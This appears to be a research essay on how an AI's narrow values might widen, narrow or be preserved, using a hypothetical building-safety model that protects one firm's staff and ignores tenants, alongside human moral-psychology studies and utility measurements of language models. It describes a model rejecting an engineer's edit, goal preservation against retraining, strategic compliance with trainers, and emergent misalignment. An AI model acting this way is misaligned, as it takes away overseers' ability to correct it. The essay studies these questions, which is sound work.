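A set of narrow values can usually be a special case of several broader ones. During training, A's model protected the staff, ignored the tenants, and earned high marks for both. The model could develop at least three broader values from that record.

| Broader value | Fit with the training record | At the next leak |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering is bad | Explains protecting the staff, but makes ignoring the tenants a mistake | Warns both floors |
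| A's interests come first | Explains both | Warns the staff, and warns the tenants only if that helps A |
| Do what was rewarded | Explains both | Depends on what it thinks counts as reward now |

A model that adopts "suffering is bad" extends its care to the tenants, and one that adopts "A's interests come first" stays partial to A. A model that adopts "do what was rewarded" withdraws its care, because it no longer gives anyone's interests weight for their own sake, even if it still sounds the alarm.

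"Suffering is bad" fits the record worst, but that doesn't rule it out, because systematizing often means giving up some old judgments. If A had never put a tenant in a training scenario, all three values would have fitted equally well.

Ngo doubts that "do what was rewarded" would last as a value. Reward is clearly defined during training but not afterwards, so he expects further systematization to favour values that apply in more situations. Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, has suggested that an AI could care about reward only in episodes that enter its training data. Ngo finds that condition messy, since an episode's inclusion might depend on what the AI does in it. Even if Ngo is right, the value that replaces reward might not be concern for the staff.

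The same ambiguity can be measured in a simpler setting. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained small networks to move through mazes toward an object of a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross. The rewards don't show whether such an agent is pursuing red objects or crosses, so they put 108 agents in new mazes containing two objects, ran each pairing 100 times, and counted which object each agent reached first. The agents generally favoured shape over colour. Their preferences were also fairly orderly, since scores that the researchers gave each object correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would favour in about 90 per cent of held-out pairs.

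The order of training mattered too. Agents that learned one goal and then another still valued features of the first. If the two goals shared a feature, its value grew, and the second goal's new feature gained much less value than it otherwise would have.

If language models behave similarly, the tenants may benefit. A's model would have learned about people in danger from human writing, and perhaps from general training as an assistant, long before A taught it who worked on the third floor. So "a person in danger" would be the shared feature, and "works for A" the new one. But the maze results may not carry over to A's model, because the maze agents saw only coloured shapes, these results come from training with a single object in the maze, and A also rewarded its model for passing some people by.

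### Does simplicity favour everyone?

According to the argument that simplicity favours extending care more widely, "protect whoever can suffer" is a simpler value than "protect whoever can suffer, if they work for A" because the second adds a condition to the first.

The argument leaves out how much information is needed to explain the record. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) treats learning as describing the training data as briefly as possible. The description consists of a model and the extra information needed to recover the data from it. Where the model predicts well, little extra information is needed. The paper is about which features a network will use, but we can add up the same two lengths for values.

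Suppose it takes 20 bits to represent "protect whoever can suffer" and *p* more bits to add "if they work for A". The record contains *n* cases in which the model ignored a tenant in danger, and the broad value needs 5 extra bits to account for each. The totals are

broad value: 20 + 5*n*

narrow value: 20 + *p*

The broad value is simpler overall only if 5*n* is less than *p*. If the narrow value had to list all of A's staff by name, *p* might be 400, and the broad value would be simpler until the record contained 80 such cases. But A's model already needs a concept of A to identify whose instructions to follow. Pointing to that concept might take only 10 bits, in which case three ignored tenants would be enough to make the narrow value simpler. These numbers are invented, but the paper's theory also implies that which feature a network learns to use depends on how much data it is trained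 on.

Relatedly, Ngo argues that a value is simple for an agent if the agent can state it in terms it already uses to understand the world. This is why it would be odd to value doing what God wants without believing in any gods. A building safety system may have a far more detailed concept of A than of suffering. It might not need the concept of suffering at all, because "do what A wants" could be its whole value.

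A bias toward simpler values can also lead a model that starts out kind to stop caring about the tenants. Ngo uses the term *value concretization* for the narrowing of a value. For example, an AI that values resources might come to value only money if money is the only resource it meets in later training. He also imagines an agent that unites all its values but one. The remaining value then looks disproportionately complicated, and dropping it is an easy way to simplify. If A's model has ten values about the staff and one about being decent to neighbours, it could unite the ten and drop its value about neighbours.

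A model that simplified its values far enough would care about nothing. A commenter on Ngo's post pointed out that the simplest values are no values at all, and Chappell's critic similarly objected that the simplest pattern ranks every outcome equally. Conservatism prevents this, and it preserves the model's indifference to the tenants as well as its care for the staff.

The strength of the pressure toward simplicity depends on a network's design. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) reports that this bias depends heavily on the activation function, the mathematical operation each unit applies to its input, and identifies tasks on which the usual bias makes performance worse.

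*Emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in many unrelated situations, is some evidence that broad solutions come easily to language models. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule for one such task but found no strong example of a model that learned the task equally well and behaved better elsewhere. However, *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the effect was sensitive to superficial properties of the training data. Models seemed to recover after a few good examples, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) considers it an open question why narrow training has such broad effects, so the effect is weak support for any claim about simple values.

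To predict what A's model would do, the engineer would need to know whether it represents an employee in danger and a tenant in danger the same way, how compactly it represents A, and whether it has a usable concept of its own reward. She would also need to know which of these representations determines who gets a warning.

It would be easy to misidentify the parts of a model that handle moral judgment. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) describes a way to check. The researchers first used pairs of sentences ending in "is morally" to find parts of 14 models that seemed to do this. They then wrote new pairs, some about morality, some about other standards such as etiquette or prudence, and some in which nobody's conduct was judged. If a part responds as strongly to the etiquette pairs as to the moral ones, it isn't specific to morality.

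The engineer could look for the parts of A's model that respond when an employee breathes gas, and see whether they also respond when a tenant breathes gas or when a fire threatens only A's servers. Parts that respond to the tenant but not the servers probably represent something like suffering, while parts that do the reverse probably represent A's interests. She could then copy the activity of these parts from one case into another, as the researchers did with pairs of sentences, and see whether that changes whom the model warns.

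### Two objections to Ngo

One objection is that an agent can settle conflicts among its values without a general rule. A commenter on Ngo's post suggested that someone with two conflicting moral rules could add a special case, so that each rule wins in some situations. The commenter compared this to chess, where experts add exceptions to their rules until they hardly think of them as rules. A's model could similarly build up many precedents about fans and staircases without adopting a principle about tenants.

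Ngo replies that unsystematized values often don't determine an answer. In the trolley cases, people who follow moral rules may approve of the switch and condemn the push, yet also say it makes no moral difference whether someone acts through a device or by hand. He expects highly capable minds to notice and fix such problems. But a large network has plenty of room for exceptions, and a list of precedents can work well for years if new cases resemble old ones. Ngo's reply is strongest when the model faces something its precedents don't cover, such as moving with A to a building where the staff and tenants share every floor.

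Another commenter argued that an agent can reason about everyone's welfare without coming to value it. The commenter's example was an agent that understands the world perfectly and loves only Alice and Bob. When it plans for whole countries, it may find it convenient to aim for a better economy for all. But it would still treat everyone else's welfare as a means, and would give it up if that were better for Alice and Bob. The commenter added that people tend to forget why they adopted such a goal and start valuing it for its own sake, but an ideal agent would not.

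Ngo accepts this for an agent with a perfect understanding of the world. Real agents don't have one, and he thinks finding a higher-level concept often changes how they understand what they valued before. Before Darwin, people had a vague idea that organisms suited their environments, and evolutionary theory replaced it with a different idea. Similarly, A's model might learn enough about injury to find that "harm to staff" was never a different kind of thing from other harm. But it could learn this and still care only about harm to staff, just as a doctor can know that all children get the same fevers and still worry most about her own children.

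So a model that seems to have extended its care to other people may not have done so. Suppose A's model finds that the best way to protect the staff is to replace every pipe in the building, and campaigns for this for two years. The tenants benefit as much as anyone. If the landlord then offered to fix the third floor a week sooner by abandoning the rest of the building, a model that cared only about the staff would accept. The engineer could learn more from that choice than from the two-year campaign. But if the model refused because it had pursued the whole building's safety for so long that it no longer checked why, the tenants would be safe because the model had, in a sense, forgotten its reason for protecting the building.

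### When replanning reaches the top

Systematization is one way for values to change as a model gets more capable. Lucassen and colleagues describe another, which starts with the ordinary skill of abandoning a plan that isn't working.

They picture an agent's plan as a stack, with its most general priority at the top and its next action at the bottom. For A's model, the stack might run from keeping A's staff safe, to clearing gas from the third floor, to running the fan by the window, to setting the fan to high. When the agent learns something new, it can check at each level whether rebuilding the plan from there would change its next action. If so, it discards everything below that level and plans again. The agent wastes time if it replans too early and rebuilds the same plan, or replans too late and keeps working on a plan it will abandon. Training on long tasks should therefore reward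 agents for replanning at the right time.

The danger is that a habit of stepping back, if general enough to be useful, may apply to every aim, including the model's highest priority. The model checks whether the fan is in the right place, then whether clearing the third floor is the right aim, and then whether it should be protecting only A's staff. If it would give up that last priority after examining it, the habit leads it to do so, and its behaviour may change suddenly. The researchers call this *CPC-destabilization*, after "counterfactual priority change". It requires both the habit and an unstable priority. It doesn't determine what replaces the old priority, so the model could end up warning the tenants or abandoning the staff.

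In one test on older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 began solving quadratic equations by factoring, and the researchers interrupted them at intervals to ask whether they should change method. GPT-4 became more likely to answer yes shortly before it switched, but GPT-3.5 did not. The paper says it used only equations that can't be factored, but two of the transcripts it prints contain equations that can be, such as 2*x*² − 32*x* + 78 = 0, whose roots are 3 and 13. Some of the switching may therefore have been unnecessary.

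In another test, the models chose between cards from the game Dominion, and the researchers looked for cycles in their preferences. GPT-4 had fewer cycles than GPT-3.5, and it chose to remove them every time it was asked about them. The paper treats this as a sign that more capable models will abandon unstable preferences once they examine them. But removing a cycle among cards helps a player win the game, so it doesn't show that the player would reconsider the goal of winning.

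Later work suggests the trend is less consistent. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajavi and Chowdhury (2026) reason that a model that prefers one option to another should usually still prefer it after that option is improved. Even the most capable models they tested often failed this test, and coherence didn't seem to come from capability itself. Models given time to reason did better, which fits the idea that thinking removes some conflicts among preferences.

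The habit of stepping back has more support. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, found a direction in the internal activity of Qwen3-8B, a small language model, that tracks how likely the model's current approach is to succeed. Pushing the activity toward "unlikely" made the model backtrack and explore alternatives, while pushing it toward "likely" made the model correct itself less. But this signal tracks whether an approach serves the model's goal, and a model can change its approach without questioning the goal. Jiang and colleagues also found that training could raise the signal for behaviour it rewarded, making the model act more confidently afterwards. A's training might therefore have made its model less inclined to step back from ignoring the tenants.

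### Measuring systematization in language models

Researchers could get direct evidence by watching a model's values become simpler. Tim Hua's short post *People Can Start Investigating AI Value Reflection and Systematization* proposes measuring this. In his example, pressure toward simplicity might lead a model to replace separate rules against stealing and cheating on a spouse with "don't harm other people". Hua doesn't think such drift is a real problem in current models, but he thinks they reason well enough about their own values for researchers to start working out how to measure it. He planned a project through SPAR, a mentoring programme for AI safety research, but it doesn't appear to have published any results.

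A commenter replying to Hua suggested how stating a value might change it. Someone who feels bad when people and some animals suffer may sum this up as "I don't like it when other beings feel bad". After repeating this often enough, they may start to feel bad about shrimp suffering, which never bothered them before. The commenter thought language models might form values in a similar way, but hadn't come up with an experiment to test this.

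Such an experiment would have to measure choices as well as statements. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) asked models which values they would encourage in a given situation, then had them advise a user, with or without reasoning first. The models' advice diverged from their stated values even when they reasoned first.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) has a design that might help show whether a model has systematized its values. It has the model choose between military targets, where striking each one would violate a different moral principle, and tests whether the model's choices among seven principles fit any consistent ranking. Researchers could run a test like this before and after a model reflects. If the model had systematized its values, its choices should fit a simpler pattern afterwards, including in cases it hadn't discussed.

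They would also have to separate systematization from other effects of thinking. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that step-by-step reasoning shifted models' measured values toward self-enhancement (such as power and achievement) and conservation (security and conformity). Neither is a shift toward impartial concern. When models repeatedly rewrote their own prompts in *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), the values they all shared were already in the first rewrite, so repetition didn't produce them.

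### Why an agent would keep the goals it has

An agent also has a reason to keep its goals unchanged, because a version of itself with different goals would usually do less to achieve the agent's current ones. A's model kept its goals when it rejected the engineer's edit. Omohundro predicted that self-improving systems would protect their utility functions from change.

The commenter who imagined Alice and Bob used this reasoning against Ngo. Suppose an agent values three things and discovers a simpler value that could replace them. Adopting it gains the agent nothing if it would lead to the same choices, and makes things worse by the agent's own standards if it would lead to different ones. The agent might use the simpler value as shorthand, but would keep checking it against the original three. So an agent will systematize deliberately only if it also wants simple or well-defined values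 enough to override some of what it already cares about. Ngo thinks most agents will want this to some degree, though he expects early advanced AIs to be more conservative than people.

Goal preservation protects a value only if the agent has some control over whether that value changes. Training can alter A's model without the model's agreement. A model that understood this might behave as its trainers wanted to give them no reason to change it, or might reason in ways meant to influence how training changes its values. But a model can't resist a change it doesn't anticipate.

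The value also has to be definite. If the model has never settled whether a contractor counts as staff, it can decide that she does without going against anything it wants to preserve. It may see the decision as discovering what it valued all along. Many small decisions like this could move the boundary a long way without any of them looking like a change of goal.

Goal preservation can even give an agent a reason to change a priority that isn't its deepest one. Lucassen and colleagues describe their unstable agent as falsely believing that its current actions serve its highest goals. If A's model protects the staff only because it believes this best reduces suffering, once it sees the tenants' situation clearly, it will start warning them in order to preserve its concern for suffering.

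Timing also matters, because an agent protects whatever goals it has when it becomes able to protect them. A model that had settled on "suffering is bad" would resist A's attempts to make it partial again, and one that had settled on "A's interests come first" would resist the engineer, however good her argument. She would therefore do better to retrain it before it can understand what she is doing and why.

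## What studies of people show about reflection and concern for outsiders

People have been examining their own values for thousands of years, and no other agent has a comparable record. If reflection tends to widen concern for outsiders, we should see this both in history and in people who have just encountered a good argument. There is some evidence in both, but the effects are modest. People who notice an inconsistency in their values can also remove it in several ways without caring about anyone new.

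### Ethics classes and meat

Some of the best evidence that moral arguments change everyday behaviour comes from a study of students' food purchases. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) divided 1,332 students in four philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside, into two groups. One group read James Rachels's argument that the pleasure of eating meat doesn't justify the suffering of factory-farmed animals. They discussed it for 50 minutes and could also watch a short film with footage from factory farms. The other group did similar work on charitable giving. The researchers then examined 13,642 campus food purchases by 495 of the students.

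Among purchases of at least $4.99, a cutoff meant to exclude most snacks, the share containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the meat group and stayed at 52 per cent in the charity group. Schwitzgebel had predicted no detectable change, while Singer and Cokelet had expected a substantial one. Many students cut down a little, but only one clearly switched to vegetarian food. The effect lasted at least several weeks. The researchers also sent students $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant, and in each group 10 per cent of the students who used one bought something without meat. But only 373 students used a voucher, so this test could easily have missed a small effect.

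Every teaching assistant who taught the meat material was a vegetarian, so the students might have been following their teachers rather than the argument. The film might also have caused most of the change. *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) tested both possibilities with 730 students, about half of whom saw the film. Most of the teaching assistants this time were not vegetarians. Meat fell from 30 to 23 per cent of these students' purchases, but stayed at about 30 per cent among 226 students outside the classes. The fall was similar whether or not the teaching assistant was a vegetarian.

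The share fell from 30 to 21 per cent with the film and from 30 to 25 per cent without it. The fall without the film was only just statistically significant, and the researchers had receipts from only 113 of the students in the classes, so it is uncertain how much the film added. The film made no detectable difference to opinions. Among students who answered both questionnaires, agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37 to 54 per cent.

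Those opinions only weakly predicted what the students ate. After the class, meat was in 20 per cent of purchases by students who called factory-farmed meat unethical and 26 per cent of purchases by the others.

It is also unclear how long such effects last. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe a 2020 study of 215 economics students by Jalil and colleagues. Half of the students' classes had a lesson on the climate effects of meat and the health benefits of eating less of it. In those classes, meat fell from about 58 to 54 per cent of students' purchases, then returned to roughly its old level by the end of the year. In a longer follow-up published in 2023, however, the same team reported a reduction of about 9 per cent that lasted three years. Because the lesson covered health as well as climate, some students may have changed their diet for their own sake.

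A lesson on meat had a good chance of showing an effect, because many students hadn't settled their opinions and could act on a new one at the next meal. The charity lesson in the 2020 study was less successful. Its students read an article by Singer against spending money on luxuries when it could save a life, and afterwards they were less inclined to say they would avoid such spending than students who had read about meat. They may have resented the challenge, and they may also have learned how much Singer counts as a luxury, such as spending $200 a month on restaurant meals.

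Years of moral reflection don't seem to make people behave better either. Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust compared professors of ethics with other professors on measures that included giving to charity, donating blood, answering students' emails and stealing library books. The ethicists did no better overall. Philosophy professors were much more likely than other professors to call eating meat morally bad, but reported eating it about as often. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that professors may take their habits from their peers, or that philosophy may have changed their behavior as much as it was going to while they were still students.

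### Arguments for giving to strangers

Charity is a closer parallel to the case of A's model, because the outsiders are people. Schwitzgebel recalls in Nautilus that he and two colleagues repeatedly failed to write an argument that increased donations, while moving stories about children rescued by charities did increase them. In *Engaging Charitable Giving* (2022), Schwitzgebel, McVey and May compared arguments and stories with control texts such as a passage from a physics textbook. In a summary of this work on his blog, The Splintered Mind (2022), Schwitzgebel says that stories consistently increased giving, while arguments had weaker effects that weren't always detectable with 200 to 300 people in each group.

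He and the psychologist Fiery Cushman then ran a contest for a better argument. Lindauer and Singer won with an appeal for donations to treat trachoma. According to Marginal Revolution's *Can Philosophy Make People Generous?* (2020), average donations were $3.98 with the best argument and $2.58 without one.

A larger follow-up, *Philosophical arguments can boost charitable giving*, began with 2,161 people, who could donate part of a $10 bonus they might receive. Those who read one of five promising arguments gave about $1 more than those who read a control text. In a second experiment, 8,982 people each read one of 90 arguments. The most effective arguments mentioned children, described what a donation would achieve, or stressed that a small sum could do a lot of good. Saying that one person is equivalent to another, the central claim of the argument from consistency, was among the features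 less predictive of an argument's effectiveness.

An early analysis of the 90 arguments, The Splintered Mind's *What Types of Argument Convince People to Donate to Charity?* (2024), had ranked appeals to equality highest, but only four arguments contained one. The six arguments that used Mengzi's method raised more on average than the rest ($3.85 against $3.38), as Schwitzgebel had expected. But a single reader identified those six, and one of the six also had eight of the ten features associated with the largest donations.

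A good argument may increase donations about as much as a picture of a child does. In *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior*, Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues (2020) asked 975 Americans how much of a $100 prize they would give away if they won it. One group first read a version of Singer's argument that ignoring distant poverty is like letting a child drown in a shallow pond. This group pledged $41.83 on average, compared with $45.51 after an emotional appeal about one child and $35.66 after no appeal.

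The evidence for the argument's effect is fairly thin. The p-value of 0.036 comes from a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect in one direction only, and the reported 95 per cent confidence interval includes zero. People who read the argument didn't report significantly more sympathy or moral responsibility than people who had read nothing, so they may have given more without caring more. They also decided in a single sitting, so the experiment can't show whether the effect lasted. Vieira, Wiegmann and Horvath (2025), in *Altruistic Behavior in Charitable Giving*, still call the evidence on rational appeals inconclusive.

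### Choosing behind a veil of ignorance

An exercise can make people reason impartially even if no one has first persuaded them that they should. The philosopher John Rawls proposed that people choose the rules of a society from behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing what place they will have in it. In 2019 Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman reported seven experiments, with 6,261 participants in total, that applied this idea to single decisions.

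In one study, Huang and her colleagues asked participants to imagine an equal chance of being any of the six people whose lives are at stake in the footbridge version of the trolley case. Participants said what they would want done, then judged the ordinary version. About 38 per cent found it acceptable to push the man, compared with 24 per cent of people who hadn't done the exercise. The exercise also made people more likely to send a real donation to the more effective of two charities. The researchers ruled out some simpler explanations, such as a general effect of taking other people's perspectives.

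By contrast, arguments that used a veil of ignorance or a similar thought experiment did no better than others in the charity data on The Splintered Mind, though there were only eight of them. Perhaps people also need to work through the exercise themselves, because reading about it doesn't make them give an answer.

The exercise produces impartiality by having the person who decides imagine an equal chance of being anyone affected, so someone has to say beforehand who is affected. If the engineer asked A's model to imagine being a random member of A's staff, it would become fairer to the staff but still ignore the tenants. The exercise also relies on self-interest, which the model may not have. The engineer could instead ask the model to plan for a leak without knowing which floor A rents. The model would then choose a plan that protected both floors, but it could go back to its old behaviour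 once it learned that A rented the third.

### How people deal with an inconsistency

When people notice that they treat similar cases differently, they sometimes respond by caring less. People often give more to one named child than to a large number of needy strangers. Deborah Small and her colleagues studied this pattern in four field experiments, described in Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication. Participants received five one-dollar bills, read a charity's letter, and put what they wished to donate in an envelope. In one experiment, the researchers told some participants about the pattern before they donated. Those participants gave less to the named child and no more to the strangers, Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic reported in 2007.

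This is a partial version of withdrawal. The participants became more even-handed, but they gave less in total and the strangers gained nothing. The result may not be reliable. In 2023 Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated parts of the study online with about a thousand people and didn't find a preference for a named child in the first place.

People can also change their beliefs about the outsiders. In a 2010 experiment, Steve Loughnan, Nick Haslam and Brock Bastian gave participants either dried beef or nuts. Those who ate the beef then said fewer kinds of animal deserved moral concern than those who ate the nuts did. In later work, when people expected to eat meat soon, they credited the animals with less of a mental life than people who expected to eat fruit did. A's model would do something similar if it decided the fourth floor was probably empty.

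A third response is to keep the original judgment and find a principle that supports it. In 2012 Schwitzgebel and Cushman reported that the order in which people read pairs of moral dilemmas affected their verdicts, because people tended to match their second verdict to their first. The order then affected which general principles they endorsed. Professional philosophers, including specialists in ethics, were affected as much as other participants. The participants seem to have wanted to be consistent, but they managed it partly by choosing principles that fitted verdicts they had already given.

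People may not need to hold a judgment to defend it. In a 2012 study, Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg asked 160 people to rate moral statements on a paper form, then used a conjuring trick to reverse the meaning of two of them. When asked to explain their answers, 69 per cent of participants missed at least one reversal, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had said minutes earlier.

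Reflection can still weaken a judgment that people can't justify, at least when somebody else supplies a good argument against it. Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Greene used the story from Haidt's study about a brother and sister who harmlessly sleep together. They gave people either a strong or a weak argument that the siblings had done nothing wrong. The strong argument was that disgust at incest evolved because of inbreeding, which contraception prevents. People who had to answer at once were about equally unmoved by both arguments. Those who had to wait two minutes condemned the siblings less after the strong argument than after the weak one.

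### Who has a wide moral circle

Surveys show how much people differ in their concern for outsiders before anyone argues with them. The Moral Expansiveness Scale, which the psychologist Charlie Crimston and colleagues published in 2016, lists 30 entities, including relatives, foreigners, murderers, chickens and trees. Respondents place each one in an inner circle of concern, an outer circle, the fringes, or outside the moral boundary. Their placements add up to a score from 0 to 90. People with higher scores tend to have more universalist values and to identify more with humanity as a whole. They also say they would sacrifice more for others, although saying so requires no sacrifice.

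When people retook a ten-item version of the scale, their second scores were moderately to highly consistent with their first. But the size of a person's moral circle also depends on how the question is worded. In a 2009 study by Simon Laham, people asked which entities to exclude from their moral circle ended up with larger circles than people asked which to include. Joshua Rottman, Crimston and Stylianos Syropoulos found in 2021 that, among people with equally wide circles, some rank animals and nature above people from other groups, while others do the reverse.

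In some respects, adults have narrower moral concern than children, which is the opposite of what we would expect if concern widened as people learned to reason. In two studies published in 2021, with 622 participants, Matti Wilks and colleagues asked five- to nine-year-olds and adults whom to save in an emergency. Many children valued a dog's life as much as a person's, and most would save ten pigs over one person. Almost all the adults would save one person over a hundred dogs or pigs. Wilks and colleagues suggest that people learn from their society to value humans so far above animals.

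In 2022 Julia Marshall and colleagues published two studies of 1,140 children and adults, the second covering five societies. Younger children generally said that parents, friends and strangers were all obliged to help someone in need. Older children and adults said that parents were more obliged than friends, and friends more than strangers, though the strength of this pattern varied by society. The adults may be right, since a relationship can be a principled reason to do more for someone. But the results make it less likely that people start out caring only about those close to them and reason their way to caring about strangers.

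Some people who reason a great deal about ethics have unusually wide concern. Many effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, give large sums to strangers. But people who already care about strangers are more likely to join such a movement, so this doesn't show that reasoning widened their concern. Education or a secure upbringing could also make people both more reflective and more generous. People who have donated an organ to a stranger tend to respond with unusual empathy to the suffering of distant others, so they may have reached a similar kind of concern through empathy instead. Lindauer and colleagues mention research in which reflection influenced moral judgment, but also research suggesting that helpful behaviour is mainly intuitive and that reflection often inhibits it.

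### Whether reasoning widened the circle in history

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), Steven Pinker defends Singer's image of reasoning as an escalator. He argues that violence has declined over the long run and that reasoning is one of the causes. For example, Enlightenment writers published arguments against judicial torture and slavery, and many governments later abolished both. Pinker thinks printing and literacy helped by exposing people to other points of view. He also credits trade and stronger states, among other causes.

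In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell give more weight to the conditions in which people live. They argue that humans evolved to be suspicious of outsiders when there are signs of disease, violence or competition for resources, and can be much more inclusive when those threats recede. On this view, widespread concern for outsiders depends on security, wealth and good institutions. Reasoning still matters because people can examine and extend their rules, but they are much more likely to do so when they feel safe. Propaganda can make people less inclusive again by making a harmless group look like a threat.

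This account makes it easier to explain why circles of concern shrink. In the American South, Black men gained the vote after the Civil War, and most lost it around the end of the nineteenth century. Jews in Germany had equal rights under the constitution of 1871, but the Nazi government stripped them of citizenship in 1935. Germany still had educated people who could follow an argument. Schwitzgebel and Rust's comparisons of ethicists with other professors included Nazi party membership in the 1930s, and according to Schwitzgebel and colleagues, ethicists behaved no better on this measure either.

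Singer claims only that reasoning pushes toward wider concern, and he accepts that other forces can overpower it, so periods when concern narrowed don't refute him. But they make his claim hard to test, especially since literacy, wealth, trade and security often rose together in the countries where concern widened. Buchanan and Powell's account seems more plausible overall, because it explains both the widening and the reversals while allowing that arguments sometimes helped.

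### Which findings could apply to a trained model

The findings about rationalization seem likely to apply to a language model. Defending a verdict that one never reached takes fluency and poor insight into one's own reasons, and a model could have both without having feelings. The order in which the engineer presents her cases could similarly affect the verdicts that A's model gives and the principles it then endorses.

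It is harder to say whether a model would care less after noticing an inconsistency, as Small's participants seemed to. Her team proposed that analytical thinking reduces sympathy for one child without creating any for the others. If the care A's model has doesn't depend on a passing feeling, thinking about the tenants may not weaken it.

Some of the change in the ethics classes probably came from social pressure. At the end of each discussion in the 2023 study, students could anonymously pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. The share who pledged ranged from 5 to 79 per cent across discussion groups. In one group, a student announced that they would pledge, which seemed to encourage others. A's model has no classmates to influence it, but its trainers' approval might have a similar effect.

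People's upbringing could influence a model through its training data. Adults wrote most of that data, so a model is more likely to learn adults' views about who matters than those of a six-year-old who would save the pigs. It might also learn to treat outsiders as less important in an emergency, even though no disease or rival tribe has ever threatened it.

The model should be easier to persuade than the students in one respect, because it sacrifices almost nothing by giving a warning, while they had to give up food they liked. But the model has been trained to ignore outsiders, and nobody had trained the students to ignore the suffering of animals.

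The students could also remember the class when they next bought lunch. An argument that persuades A's model in the afternoon will have no effect on a leak that night unless the model stores its conversation with the engineer or A trains it on the result.

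## What measurements show about whom current models favour

Researchers can ask a language model the same question thousands of times, changing one detail at a time, which they can't do with a class of students. Several research groups have used this method to measure which people, animals and principles current models favour.

### From forced choices to a utility

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time, asked which one the model would prefer, and accepted only "A" or "B" as an answer. Models sometimes favour whichever option comes first, so the researchers asked each question in both orders and pooled the answers. For each pair tested, this gave them the probability that a model chooses one outcome over the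 other, for example 63 per cent.

They then looked for utilities that would reproduce these probabilities. They used a model named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in which the utility of an outcome varies from one occasion to the next around an average *μ*, with a spread *σ*. On each occasion the chooser takes whichever outcome is higher at that moment, so

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*(*x*)² + *σ*(*y*)²) ),

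where Φ converts a distance along the bell curve into a probability. If the averages are equal, the probability is 50 per cent, and it approaches certainty as they move apart.

Researchers can fit utilities to almost any set of choices, so Mazeika and colleagues checked how well the fitted utilities matched models' choices on test pairs. The match improved with model size. They also found that, for the largest models, under 1 per cent of sampled triples formed preference cycles of the kind A's model had over the contractor. They concluded that large models have value systems and aren't merely repeating opinions from their training data.

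That conclusion assumes that a model has a preference about each pair, because the format doesn't allow "neither" or "it depends". It also assumes that a model's inconsistent answers are random variation around one fixed ranking, and that its answers about two imaginary states of the world indicate what it would do.

### Ten lives for one

To compare lives in different countries, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of lives in each outcome. For each country they fitted a curve of the form

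*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*,

where *N* is the number of lives, *a* is how much the model responds to numbers, and *b* is the utility of one life. They could then work out how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, about ten American lives equalled one Japanese life. The model also ranked lives in the United States below lives in China, and those below lives in Pakistan. It valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

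If the utilities measure care at all, this is care that favours some people over others. It isn't loyalty to a principal, since OpenAI is an American company. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that models get their values largely from their training text. One of their reasons is that the utilities of different companies' models become more alike as the models get larger. If they're right, the ranking of countries may be a by-product of how people write about those countries.

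The figure of ten also depends on how strongly a model responds to the number of people saved. If two models each choose to save one Japanese person over one American 63 per cent of the time, and every *σ* is 1, the two lives differ in utility by 0.46 in both models. The number of Americans that would make up the difference is the *N* for which *a* ln *N* = 0.46, which is 1.6 for a model with an *a* of 1 and 10 for a model with an *a* of 0.2. The second model doesn't favour Japan any more than the first, but it responds less to the number of people saved, so the same mild preference produces a much higher exchange rate.

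GPT-4o gave no reason for its ranking because it could only answer with a letter. Mazeika and colleagues say that a model may deny preferring one country's people if asked directly. Such a denial offers no principled ground for the ranking, and it suggests that the model would reject the ranking if it noticed it. In an online discussion of the paper, Mazeika said that letting models reason before they answer brings the exchange rates much closer to 1. The unequal rates may therefore describe a model's first reaction better than its considered view.

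### The same question inside a different task

The basic procedure still works on newer models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated it with seven, including GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, on outcomes about religion, animals, countries and policy. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices on average, and 93.4 per cent of those about countries, so the choices aren't random. But the paper also found that such preferences fail to become incentives, so it is doubtful that a high utility predicts what a model will work for.

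*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model has one ranking of outcomes or several. The researchers asked five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, to make the same choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and with no task. The models could reason for up to 768 tokens, roughly a page of text, before choosing. In one experiment, the models compared 50 outcomes, including averting one death in each of seven world regions.

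The overall order of the 50 outcomes hardly changed between tasks, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. Trhlik and colleagues call this unsurprising, because Mazeika and colleagues had already found that different models rank saving a life above receiving money, and receiving money above debt. The order within a category was less stable. Claude, for instance, ranked debts higher when it was writing a Reddit post. For outcomes about human life, the correlation between the two tasks whose rankings differed most was only 0.42 for Qwen3-30B and 0.59 for Llama-3.3-70B, compared with 0.96 for Claude. But when Claude was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above averting a death for six of the seven regions. It did this for two regions when writing the video script, and for none in the other tasks.

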